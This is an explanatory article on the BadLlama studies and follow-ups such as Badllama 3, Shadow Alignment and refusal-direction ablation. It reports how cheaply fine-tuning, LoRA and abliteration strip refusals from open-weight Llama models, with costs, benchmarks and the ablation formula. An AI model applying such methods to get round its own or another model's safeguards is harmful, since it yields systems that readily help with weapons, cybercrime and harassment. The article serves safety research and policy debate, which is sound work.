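# BadLlama and the cheap removal of safety fine-tuning from Llama 2

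## Llama 2, its safety training and the question BadLlama asked

BadLlama is a modified copy of Llama 2-Chat, a language model that Meta released to the public in July 2023 and had trained to refuse most harmful requests. Four researchers made BadLlama by training the model to stop refusing. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reported that this cost less than $200 and left the model's general abilities broadly intact. The experiment addressed whether safety training can prevent misuse of a model that anyone can retrain. This mattered because Meta had released the model itself, not just access to it, and its case that this was safe rested in good part on the training that the researchers undid. Llama 2 is now a historical model, but other groups have since removed the refusals of much stronger ones, and people still disagree about whether companies should publish models in this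 form.

### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training sets the weights, which then determine how the model behaves. A model's size is roughly its number of weights, which is about 13 billion for Llama 2 13B.

Most of the training is pre-training. The model reads text in small units called tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Meta's technical paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reports that pre-training used 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources and, for the whole family of models, 3.3 million hours of work by graphics processors. The result is a base model, which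 continues text and has not been trained to refuse anything. Given a question, it may produce an answer or four more questions of the same kind, since both follow questions on the internet.

Meta left out websites with a lot of personal information but did no further filtering of the pre-training text. In a sample of the English part, an automatic classifier rated about 0.2% of documents as more likely toxic than not. Touvron and colleagues argued that an unfiltered base model is useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and can be safety-tuned with fewer examples. They added that nobody should deploy the base models without substantial safety tuning. Whatever Llama 2 learned about crime or abuse from the public web was therefore already in its weights when safety training began.

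Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Meta used two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, annotators write a prompt and a good answer to it, and the model trains on the pair as it did on web text, except that only its errors on the answer are used to adjust the model. Meta stopped after 27,540 such examples, having found that fewer, carefully written examples worked better than millions of mediocre ones from outside datasets.

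The other kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from variants of the model and marks the better one. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Its training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

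−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here y_c is the answer the annotator chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's, so the reward model learns to reproduce the annotators' preferences and can then score answers that no person has read.

Meta used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the 70B chat model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. Meta also trained the smaller models on these selected answers, so the 13B model behind BadLlama learned its chat behaviour partly from the 70B model. Late in the process, Meta added proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that adjusts the weights to raise the expected score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

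### The release of July 2023

The release of the first Llama had already shown how hard it is to control who gets a model's weights. Meta offered that model, which came only as a base model, to researchers who applied for it. In an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, one of the BadLlama researchers recalled that someone put the weights on a file-sharing network within a couple of weeks.

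When Meta released Llama 2, it dropped the application process for researchers. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) announced that the model and its weights were free for research and commercial use. Llama 2 was therefore an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter its weights. ChatGPT and Claude were closed models, which ran only on servers that their developers or the developers' partners controlled. Meta published Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights), each as a base model and as a fine-tuned Chat version. Touvron and colleagues explained in a footnote that Meta had also trained a 34-billion-weight model but held it back because there had not been time to test it sufficiently for harmful behaviour.

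Meta argued that releasing the models openly was safer as well as more useful, since thousands of outside developers could stress-test them and find problems quickly. The release came with a guide to responsible use and a policy that forbade certain uses. These documents instruct users and may have legal force, but a copy of the model on a private computer runs just as well for someone who ignores them.

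### How Meta taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Safety fine-tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and Meta's had three stages.

Meta began Llama 2's safety training with demonstrations, in which annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe answer and then wrote the safe answer the model should give. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful conduct, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine. Annotators varied the style of attack, using role play, false premises and deliberate misspelling. A few thousand examples were enough for the model to write safe replies that were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta then switched to RLHF.

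For the RLHF stage, Meta trained a second reward model for safety alone, because a single reward model has trouble scoring answers when the most helpful one is also the most dangerous. Training used the safety score when Meta had tagged a prompt as risky or the score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. To test the effect of safety data, Touvron and colleagues held the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data in steps from nothing to about 100,000. Safety scores improved a great deal and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. The model wrongly refused more prompts as the safety data increased, but still only about 0.05% of ordinary ones. It wrongly refused a larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

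The last stage was context distillation. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collected the more careful answer, and then fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the prompt alone. The model learned to answer as if the sentence were always there. The method sometimes produced vague, preachy replies, so Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

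More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, also took part in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Gade and colleagues wrote that Meta hired these people for the first stage of training, but Meta described them as testers. Over several rounds on the 7B model, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

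Meta then had human raters judge the answers of its own and competing models to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Three raters scored each answer on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety guidelines. The Llama 2-Chat models did as well as the competition or better at every size. Touvron and colleagues cautioned that the content standards were Meta's own and probably favoured Meta's models, and that the testing had concentrated on English. It was still a serious effort by the standards of 2023, and Jeffrey Ladish, one of the BadLlama researchers, told Filan that he thought Meta's team had done "a pretty decent job".

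### Two protections, one of which travels with the weights

Gade and colleagues described two main controls on misuse for a company that serves a model from its own machines. The first is filtering, in which the company's software checks each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The filter may be a list of forbidden words or a second language model that reads both requests and answers. The second is safety fine-tuning, which changes the model itself.

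A filter is a separate program that works because every request passes through the company's servers. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machine, which has no filter unless they install one. Meta published sample code for checking inputs and outputs, but a person with bad intentions has no reason to use it. Refusals are produced by the weights, and they are the only technical protection that comes with the download of an open-weight model.

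When Llama 2 launched, Meta noted that developers who used the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, could use that service's content filters. The same announcement recommended the model for local use on Windows. Microsoft (2023) told developers that they could fine-tune language models on their own PCs if they had a good enough graphics processor. It meant this as a convenience for people with specialised needs, and it was one for nearly all of them. But fine-tuning a model on a law firm's documents also changes the weights that produce its refusals.

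### The hypothesis and the gap in Meta's paper

Gade and colleagues hypothesized that safety fine-tuning is reversible, and that fine-tuning would remove safeguards at least as effectively as it adds them. They had some reason to expect this, because users had been finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. A jailbroken model gives competent answers to questions it normally declines, so it must still have the ability to answer them.

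BadLlama also makes an economic argument. It estimates that, at $1.50 per processor-hour, pre-training Llama 2 13B cost about $553,000 and pre-training the whole family cost nearly $5 million. Few people who want to misuse a language model could afford that. If removing the refusals cost a few hundred dollars, releasing the weights would give those people a model they could never have built. The estimate covers only the computing for pre-training. It leaves out what Meta spent on annotators and testers, which would be the natural figure to use in judging how much safety work the $200 undid.

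Meta's paper did not discuss this possibility. Its tests were extensive, but all of them involved prompting models whose weights had not been altered since Meta trained them. On misuse, Meta acknowledged that some users would have bad intentions, mentioned bioterrorism and cybercrime, and said it had tuned the models to avoid such topics and had tried to "diminish any capabilities" they might offer. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, a companion paper to BadLlama, observed that Meta had described its safety training and red-teaming in detail without discussing hostile fine-tuning. They thought the omission was serious because a company cannot recall weights once it has released them. In a forum post about the same work, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, the team called this a failure to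 discuss a "basic threat model".

The criticism may be unfair. Meta published the base models, which had no refusals to remove, on the same day. A company that wanted to stop people from obtaining an unrestricted Llama 2 would probably not have done that. It seems more likely that Meta built the refusals for ordinary users, who wanted an assistant that behaved well as delivered, and expected technical users to change the model as they pleased. On that reading, BadLlama tested whether the refusals could withstand deliberate removal, which Meta had never claimed they could.

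Pranav Gade, the first author, granted part of this objection in an online discussion. He wrote that it was no surprise that one can train an unrestricted assistant from a base model, but that in his limited experience such models were less helpful than one made from the Chat version. Training Llama 2-Chat to follow instructions, as distinct from refusing them, took months of expensive work, and the experiment tested whether someone could keep the results of that work while removing the refusals. The objection seems right about what Meta intended, but it does not settle whether the refusals protect anybody from a person who has the weights. That question matters because Meta had listed its safety fine-tuning among the reasons to regard the release as responsible.

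Gade saw a second use for the technique in testing what models can do. When a model declines to explain how to make a bomb, a tester cannot tell from the refusal whether it lacks the information or was trained to withhold it. Removing the refusals makes it possible to find out. Later evaluation tools used the same idea. The software that accompanies *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) makes versions of a model without safeguards so that researchers can measure the capabilities the safeguards were suppressing.

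### Who did the work

The project came out of the summer 2023 session of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones. Gade and Simon Lermen were the scholars, and Ladish was their mentor. Ladish directs Palisade Research and previously helped build the information security team at the AI company Anthropic. Charlie Rogers-Smith, also of Palisade, was the fourth author. Palisade supported the work, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, provided computing power.

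Ladish told Filan that the group's first target was Alpaca, a version of the original Llama that a Stanford team had fine-tuned to follow instructions and to refuse some harmful ones. A few weeks in, Meta released Llama 2 with far more thorough safety training, and the group switched to it because it was a better test. Ladish thought most people would have guessed that the safety training could be removed, but nobody had tried it. Neither he nor Gade doubted that it would work to some degree, but they did not know whether it would be cheap.

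The researchers had an interest in the answer. In *About Palisade*, Palisade Research describes itself as a nonprofit that informs policymakers about AI risks and aims to slow potentially dangerous research, and Ladish said he wanted to make the point clearly in public. Gade and colleagues posted their paper on 31 October 2023, after two other groups had reported similar findings earlier that month. The Gade paper covers the 13B model and ordinary fine-tuning. The companion paper extends the work to the 70B model using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed.

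## Palisade's experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3

*unRLHF*, a forum post by Gade, Ladish and Lermen (12 October 2023), gave an early public account of the BadLlama work and put its cost at about $160. It presented the work as an argument against releasing model weights, as well as a way to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. BadLlama and its companion paper on low-rank adaptation (LoRA) came out at the end of that month. In July 2024, another Palisade researcher removed the safety fine-tuning from Llama 3 and reported that this took minutes and cost a few dollars at most.

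### BadLlama

Gade and colleagues produced BadLlama by training Llama 2-Chat 13B to stop refusing. They then gave the same harmful requests to BadLlama, the original Llama 2-Chat 13B, and an "uncensored" 13B model that other developers had made from Llama 2 and released publicly. The uncensored model ranked highest among models of its kind on a public leaderboard, so its responses showed what people could already do without the researchers' work.

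The first set of requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 to test jailbreaks. It contains 520 harmful instructions, such as a request for a program that exploits weaknesses in an operating system. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Llama 2-Chat refused 515 of the instructions (99.03%), the uncensored model refused 69 (13.26%), and BadLlama refused 11 (2.11%).

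The researchers also gave each model more than one attempt at each instruction. BadLlama refused 0.38% of the instructions with two attempts and none with three, while Llama 2-Chat still refused 98.65% with three. Repeated attempts are a fair test of an open-weight model because someone running a private copy can ask as often as they like without any company noticing.

AdvBench has weaknesses as a test of misuse. Gade and colleagues found that 24 of its instructions were slight variations on how to build a bomb, and that it lacked requests about large-scale harms such as biological weapons. Lermen and colleagues counted a further 19 that mention insider trading and 17 that mention a government database. A model that complies with one request in such a group will probably comply with the rest, so the benchmark contains fewer separate tests than its size suggests. The team therefore put little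 effort into scoring AdvBench and built its own benchmark, RefusalBench.

RefusalBench has 783 requests in seven categories: weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illicit activities and misinformation. The researchers wrote some prompts by hand and had GPT-4 write about ten similar ones for each. The resulting set has wider coverage than AdvBench but is still somewhat repetitive, because the 783 requests come from fewer than a hundred handwritten prompts.

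Three contractors read every answer, in random order and without knowing which model had written it, and decided whether it was a refusal. The researchers settled the 3% of cases where the contractors disagreed. Llama 2-Chat refused almost every request. The uncensored model followed between 60% and 80% of requests, depending on the category. BadLlama followed 99.5% in most categories and 90% of the requests for hate speech.

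A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, for example by answering a milder question. To catch this, the researchers asked one person to rate each answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). Llama 2-Chat was completely unhelpful throughout. The uncensored model was moderately helpful, and BadLlama scored higher in every category, averaging between moderately and very helpful. A contractor also ranked the three models' answers to each request. BadLlama ranked above the uncensored model in every category except hate speech.

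Finally, the researchers ran eight common tests of general ability to see whether the training had damaged the model. BadLlama scored slightly below Llama 2-Chat on most of them and slightly above it on one, a set of elementary science questions. The researchers had tried only to remove refusals. They expected that fine-tuning could also make the model better at deception or harassment, but they had not trained it for that.

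### LoRA and the 70B model

A 70B model is more than five times the size of BadLlama, and fine-tuning all of its weights requires a lot of hardware. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to avoid this. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by large tables of weights. For one such table W the output is h = Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W, while LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction:

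h = Wx + BAx

A and B are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. If B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, they hold 8,000 numbers together, and training adjusts only those. B starts filled with zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins. Lermen and colleagues also stored the original weights at reduced precision to save memory. With both methods, they needed one graphics processor and less than $200 to rent it and generate the training examples.

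The original 70B model refused 744 of RefusalBench's 783 requests, or 95%. The altered model refused 5, with no more than two in any category, and on AdvBench it refused 5 of 520. Its general abilities did not suffer. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text. Differences this small are probably not meaningful. The team applied the same method to the 7B and 13B models, with similar results.

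The paper also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak. The jailbreak alone cut the refusal rates of the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to between 35% and 55%. With the same jailbreak, the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none of the requests. Users of the fine-tuned models also didn't need to find a jailbreak.

A later version of the paper, from May 2024, added Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral whose internal design differs from Llama's. Mixtral's refusals also fell. Its MMLU score slipped from 68.3% to 67.6% and its HellaSwag score from 85.9% to 85.3%.

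### The cost comparison

BadLlama assumes a price of $1.50 for an hour on one graphics processor. Meta used 368,640 such hours to pre-train the 13B model, which would cost about $553,000 at that price. The team removed the model's refusals for less than $200, which would buy about 133 hours. The computing for pre-training therefore cost more than 2,700 times as much as the computing for removing refusals. With the forum post's figure of $160, the ratio is about 3,500.

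These prices cover only the training run. The researchers also spent part of a summer learning what worked, and neither paper gives a cost for their time. Someone who already knew the method could skip most of that work, so the low figure is a fair guide to the cost of repeating the training, but not of developing the method.

The ratio mostly reflects how much pre-training went into the weights Meta released. It does not measure what removing refusals added, since someone who wanted an unrestricted assistant could also have started from the base model.

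### Badllama 3

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) repeated the experiment on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, which Meta had released that spring. The paper began as a four-week project for an AI alignment course from the education organisation BlueDot.

Volkov compared three methods. The first, by then the industry standard, was LoRA with the original weights stored at reduced precision. The second, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), trains an add-on that adjusts the model's intermediate calculations at chosen points. It trains 10 to 30 times fewer numbers than LoRA. The third, abliteration, edits the weights directly, without further training, to suppress a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal.

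Removing the safety fine-tuning from the 8B model with LoRA took 5 minutes on one data-centre processor and cost less than $0.50. The 70B model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. On a free online computing service, the 8B model took half an hour. The resulting add-on is smaller than 100 megabytes, so one person can train it and others can attach it to their own copies of Llama without further training.

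Volkov wrote that the newer methods cut computing time by a further factor of three to five. His fastest result for the 8B model, one minute, fits that claim. For the 70B model, he reported 30 minutes instead of 45, a factor of only 1.5.

To measure compliance he used HarmBench, a newer collection of 510 harmful prompts, and left out those that involve images. The score is the attack success rate:

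ASR = (1/N) Σ c(yᵢ, bᵢ)

N is the number of prompts, yᵢ is the model's answer to prompt i, and bᵢ is the harmful behaviour the prompt asks for. The classifier c returns 1 if the answer matches the behaviour and 0 otherwise. On six of HarmBench's seven categories, the original 8B model scored 0–23%, and after LoRA training it scored 86–97%. The 70B model's scores rose from 6–40% to 91–100%. It started higher because the original model already complied with about two in five prompts in the misinformation and cybercrime categories.

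The results were different for the seventh category, copyright. The 8B model's score fell from 27% to 17% after LoRA training, and the 70B model's barely changed, from 33% to 32%. HarmBench scores these prompts by checking whether the model has reproduced the protected text, and removing refusals does not help a model reproduce text it has not memorised.

Volkov found little loss of general ability. Across six short tests, the average score after LoRA training fell by about 1.5 points for the 8B model and 0.7 points for the 70B model. Scores in school mathematics fell more, from 76% to 68% for the 8B model and from 92% to 87% for the 70B. The tests were abridged versions of standard ones, and the 8B model gained more than four points on one of the others, so some of the drop is probably noise. The drop is still worth checking with the full mathematics test.

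| Paper | Models | Reported cost of removal | Effect on harmful requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gade and colleagues, October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200 | AdvBench refusals fell from 99.03% to 2.11% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues, October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B; later Mixtral | Under $200, including training examples | 70B: refusals fell from 744 to 5 of 783 on RefusalBench | 70B: up one point on both tests |
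| Volkov, July 2024 | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Under $0.50 (8B) and under $2.50 (70B), with existing training examples | 70B: compliance rose from 6–40% to 91–100% in six HarmBench categories | Average down 1.5 points (8B) and 0.7 points (70B) |

### From hundreds of hours to minutes

Badllama 3 opens with Volkov's claim that better algorithms had reduced the processor time needed to remove safety training from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. An appendix explains where these figures come from, and they are weaker evidence than the claim suggests.

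The first figure is an estimate that Volkov derived from Stanford's Alpaca, which took 24 processor-hours to fine-tune at the 7B size. He scaled this up to Llama 65B in proportion to the number of weights, which gives 65/7 × 24, or about 223 hours. Alpaca dates from 2023, not 2022. The Stanford team was also teaching a base model to follow instructions, a different task from removing refusals from a finished assistant.

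The 2023 figure came from private communication with BadLlama's authors. It is roughly consistent with their published costs, although $160 at $1.50 an hour would buy about 107 hours, a little more than "tens".

Volkov tried to compare models of equal ability, and chose Llama 65B because its MMLU score of about 68% matched that of Llama 3 8B. A good part of the saving therefore came from Meta, which had fitted the same ability into an eighth of the weights. A smaller model is cheaper to fine-tune for any purpose. BadLlama fits this comparison poorly, because Lermen and colleagues measured an MMLU score of only 62% for Llama 2-Chat 70B.

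Comparing models of the same size is fairer. Removing the safety fine-tuning from the 70B version of Llama 2-Chat cost less than $200 in 2023, and removing it from the 70B version of Llama 3 cost less than $2.50 in 2024. But the 2023 figure included making the training examples, while Volkov reused examples that the team had made for its first two papers. Both figures are also upper limits. The cost very likely fell, perhaps by a lot, but these papers do not establish by how much. Most people who might want to remove the fine-tuning could already afford $200, so the further fall makes less practical difference than the ratio suggests.

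### Willingness and competence

A refusal rate measures whether a model tries to answer, not whether the answer is right. Volkov himself pointed out that a model could get a high attack success rate while producing gibberish. He wrote that his models' harmful answers looked reasonably good "to the naked eye" and promised a proper measurement in a later version.

BadLlama also rated how helpful the answers were, but all the ratings came from one person. The paper describes hiding the models' identities from the contractors who judged refusals, but does not mention doing so for the helpfulness ratings. It also does not report that the rater had any training in weapons or computer security. An untrained reader can tell whether an answer is detailed and relevant but not whether its instructions would work, and language models often give fluent wrong answers. The general tests give the ratings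 some indirect support, because a model that still answers exam questions as well as before has presumably kept its knowledge of more dangerous subjects. However, those tests do not measure how much it knew about those subjects in the first place.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* later tried to measure compliance and knowledge together for the Llama family. It multiplies the share of dangerous biology requests that a model complies with by the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, then compares the product before and after the removal of safeguards. A model that complies with everything but knows nothing gets only the score that guessing earns, about 25% on a test with four options per question. The paper reported that the difference grew with model size because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to block. This is a better measure than a refusal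 rate alone, although a multiple-choice score does not by itself show that the answers would help anyone do harm.

The refusal percentages look more exact than they are. For the altered 70B model, Lermen and colleagues searched automatically for refusal phrases and also had a person read all of the answers, then used the higher count. For the original Llama 2-Chat, they used only the search. The team's first account, in October 2023, gave 618 refusals for the original model and 3 for the altered one, while the later paper gives 744 and 5. The paper does not explain the large change in the baseline. The effect is so big that either pair of numbers leads to the same conclusion, but a study that found a smaller drop, such as from 95% to 80%, would need a much more accurate way of counting refusals.

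After training the 70B model, Lermen and colleagues added an eighth category to RefusalBench, copyright, with 103 requests. They noted that their training examples did not cover this subject, which implies that they did cover the other seven. The model's 5 refusals in 783 requests across those seven therefore measure only how it handled kinds of request it had been trained to answer. With copyright included, its refusal rate was 1.9%, which works out at about 12 refusals among the 103 copyright requests. The researchers took this as a sign that the loss of refusals had spread to a new subject. The evidence for this is thin, because many of the copyright requests were fairly harmless and the paper gives no count for the original model on them.

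### What outsiders could check

Both 2023 papers withheld the altered weights, the training examples and the exact method. Lermen and colleagues explained that people could misuse a released model directly or use a published method to make their own. They kept the weights under ordinary security precautions and offered RefusalBench on request.

This decision seems reasonable, as the team did not need to publish a recipe to make its point about cost. But no outsider can repeat the work exactly or check how closely the training examples resembled the test requests. Volkov could use the original examples because he worked at Palisade, so Badllama 3 is not an independent replication.

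The secrecy also left a disagreement about the method unresolved. Gade and colleagues wrote that BadLlama cost less than $200 even without LoRA or similar shortcuts, while Volkov described the same paper as an example of LoRA fine-tuning on the 13B model. The most likely explanation is a mix-up, since the team had trained 13B models with and without LoRA, and the LoRA version belongs to the companion paper. Gade and colleagues were describing their own experiment, so their account deserves more weight. The disagreement does not affect the refusal rates, but it affects the claim about falling processor time. If BadLlama used ordinary fine-tuning, some of the reduction in processor time between 2023 and 2024 came from switching to LoRA, which was already available in 2023.

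Badllama 3 promised a second version on 12 August 2024, with evaluations that others could reproduce and a comparison of answer quality against the original model. That version was also to have included scores on AdvBench and RefusalBench, and Palisade's own tests of abliteration. For abliteration, the first version had relied on weights from the method's inventors. Volkov had listed reproducible evaluations among the project's contributions in his summary for the BlueDot course.

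The second version does not seem to have appeared. In January 2026, the public record of Volkov's preprint still listed only the version of 1 July 2024. Palisade Research's project page, *Badllama 3*, linked to the same preprint in February 2026. This series of papers therefore still lacks the measurement of quality that would have answered the most important criticism of the refusal rates.

### An independent result: Shadow Alignment

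*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides better, independent support for BadLlama. Its researchers worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They published in the same month as BadLlama, and the two groups had worked without knowing of each other.

Yang and colleagues removed the refusals of eight models from five organisations, including the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat, the Emirati model Falcon, and models from two Chinese developers. For each model they used 100 harmful questions with answers and no more than one hour of processor time. They pointed out that Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples, a thousand times as many, to build the refusals in Llama 2-Chat. They changed all of the weights instead of using LoRA, and left the 70B model for later because they lacked the hardware.

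Their test avoids the main weakness of RefusalBench. It had 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malicious software, three subjects they had kept out of the training examples. They filtered the answers by rule, then checked the rest by hand, because models sometimes began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Gade and colleagues cited the results for Llama 2-Chat, in which the altered 7B model gave harmful answers 98.5% of the time and the 13B model 99.5%. The training had evidently removed refusals in general, not just for particular kinds of question. The effect carried over to longer conversations and to French and Chinese, although the training examples were single exchanges in English.

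Yang and colleagues also described their procedure, so others can check their work in a way that they can't check the Palisade papers. Both they and Lermen and colleagues later presented their papers at a 2024 workshop on secure and trustworthy language models. Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* noted at the time that a paper by Qi and colleagues, which also covered a closed model, appeared a day after Shadow Alignment and reached a very similar conclusion by different methods.

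The finding has held for at least some later models. In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reported that the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger open-weight model from China, were also easy to remove. Together, these results leave little doubt that people with access to the weights could cheaply remove the refusals of the open models of 2023 and 2024, and that the models remained broadly as capable as before.

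### The base-model objection

It is less clear how much this mattered for Llama 2, since people could also start from the base model. Gade replied that starting there gives a less helpful assistant. Yang and colleagues similarly explained that they worked on chat models because a base model does not follow instructions well or hold a conversation, so a chat model without its refusals is easier to misuse.

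The uncensored model in the BadLlama paper tests this reply because, as Gade explained, its developers had started from the base model. It refused more often than BadLlama, and the person who rated the answers found its answers less helpful in every category. Someone who wanted help with a harmful task would apparently have been better off with the altered Chat model.

However, different people made the two models with different training examples, so the gap may reflect the quality of the examples rather than the starting point. The uncensored model's refusal rate on AdvBench also fell to 5% with two attempts and to 2.11% with three, which was BadLlama's rate on the first attempt. Turning a base model into an assistant is not necessarily expensive either. Yang and colleagues cited earlier work in which 1,000 examples were enough to teach a base model to follow instructions. Meta used far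 more examples than that to train Llama 2-Chat and presumably got a better assistant, but a person with one harmful task in mind may not need a very good one.

Much of the objection therefore holds. Removing Llama 2's refusals gave people a more helpful version of something they could already get, and the evidence for how much more helpful comes from the opinions of one or two raters. The experiment would matter more for a model whose developer released only the chat version, because there would be no base model to start from. It would also matter more if training after the base stage had added abilities that outsiders could not cheaply reproduce.

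The objection does not show that the refusals were effective protection. If people could get an unrestricted assistant by either altering the Chat model or training the base model, the refusals in Llama 2-Chat stopped only those who were unwilling or unable to do either. That may still be a large group, since most people who ask a chatbot for something harmful have probably never fine-tuned a model. But once somebody had made the small add-on that Volkov described, others could use it without fine-tuning anything themselves.

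## Why so little training removes refusals

Removing refusals costs little for two reasons. LoRA and reduced-precision storage make any fine-tuning of a large model cheap, and safety training seems to change a model in a narrow way that a little further training can undo. The first reason can be shown mostly by arithmetic, but the second rests on studies of what happens inside a model when it refuses, and researchers still disagree about parts of it.

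### The arithmetic of LoRA

LoRA keeps a table of weights W fixed and trains only the two narrow tables B and A, whose product is added to W. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million numbers, while B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows (these sizes are illustrative, not Palisade's). B and A together hold 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, so LoRA trains 1/256 as many numbers as ordinary fine-tuning would.

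Engineers call the shared width, 16 here, the rank of the update. For a square table with d rows and an update of rank r, the saving is d²/(2dr), or d/(2r), so halving the rank doubles the saving. Volkov put the saving in standard uses at three to four orders of magnitude. Using a lower rank than in the illustration, or attaching the add-on to only some of the tables, would produce this larger saving.

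LoRA also limits what the update can do. A reduces the 8,192 numbers that enter the table to 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction to the output. The correction can change the output in only 16 independent directions out of 8,192, however long the training runs. This would be a severe restriction if removing refusals required rebuilding much of the model, so Palisade's success with LoRA was early evidence that such rebuilding was unnecessary.

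### Fitting a 70B model on one processor

Ordinary fine-tuning takes far more memory than running a model. Volkov cited more than 780 gigabytes for a 65B Llama model, which is about 12 bytes per weight. The weight itself usually takes two bytes. Most of the rest holds values used to update the weight, such as the adjustment computed from the current examples and running averages of earlier adjustments. LoRA needs these values only for A and B. It saves much less computing time than memory, because every training example still passes through all of the original weights.

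The remaining problem is fitting those weights in memory. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, while a typical high-end data-centre processor in 2023 had 80 gigabytes of memory. Quantization solves this by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a program might round every weight in a group to the nearest tenth between −0.8 and 0.7, storing 0.237 as 0.2. Lermen and colleagues estimated that a 70B model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes at eight bits per weight and at least 35 at four.

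Rounding this coarse would erase most of the adjustments made in ordinary fine-tuning, because they are much smaller than the gap between two permitted values. LoRA avoids this problem by leaving the rounded weights unchanged and training only A and B, which the program can keep at higher precision. Edward Hu and colleagues published LoRA in 2021, and Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined it with quantization in 2023. According to Volkov, Dettmers's group showed that the combination matched the performance of training at full 16-bit precision.

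Neither method is specific to safety, and neither explains why fine-tuning on 100 examples in the Shadow Alignment experiments removed refusals that Meta had built with about 100,000 safety examples. The explanation has to come from how a model refuses.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to the numbers in it. Unlike the model's weights, activations depend on the prompt. A list of 8,192 activations can be treated as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions, and many researchers think that models represent concepts such as sentiment or truth as directions in this space.

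Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

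r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests, such as their subject or length, and leaves what the harmful requests have in common.

A difference between averages shows only that the model processes the two groups differently. To test whether r controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues erased it from the activations while the model was running:

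x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x is a list of activations, r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂. For example, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). This removes the part of x that lies along r̂ and keeps everything at right angles to it. Refusals fell sharply on a set of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers instead added r to the activations on 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

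This result makes abliteration possible. Because the weights produce the activations, a person who has the weights can change them once so that their outputs have no component along r, then run the altered model like any other. Arditi and colleagues showed mathematically that this has the same effect as erasing the direction during use. The method requires harmful requests but no training or harmful answers, and the computing for a 70B model cost them less than $5. The change to each table is the product of one column and one row, which is the same as a rank-one LoRA update. A rank-16 LoRA update can therefore easily represent a change that removes refusals.

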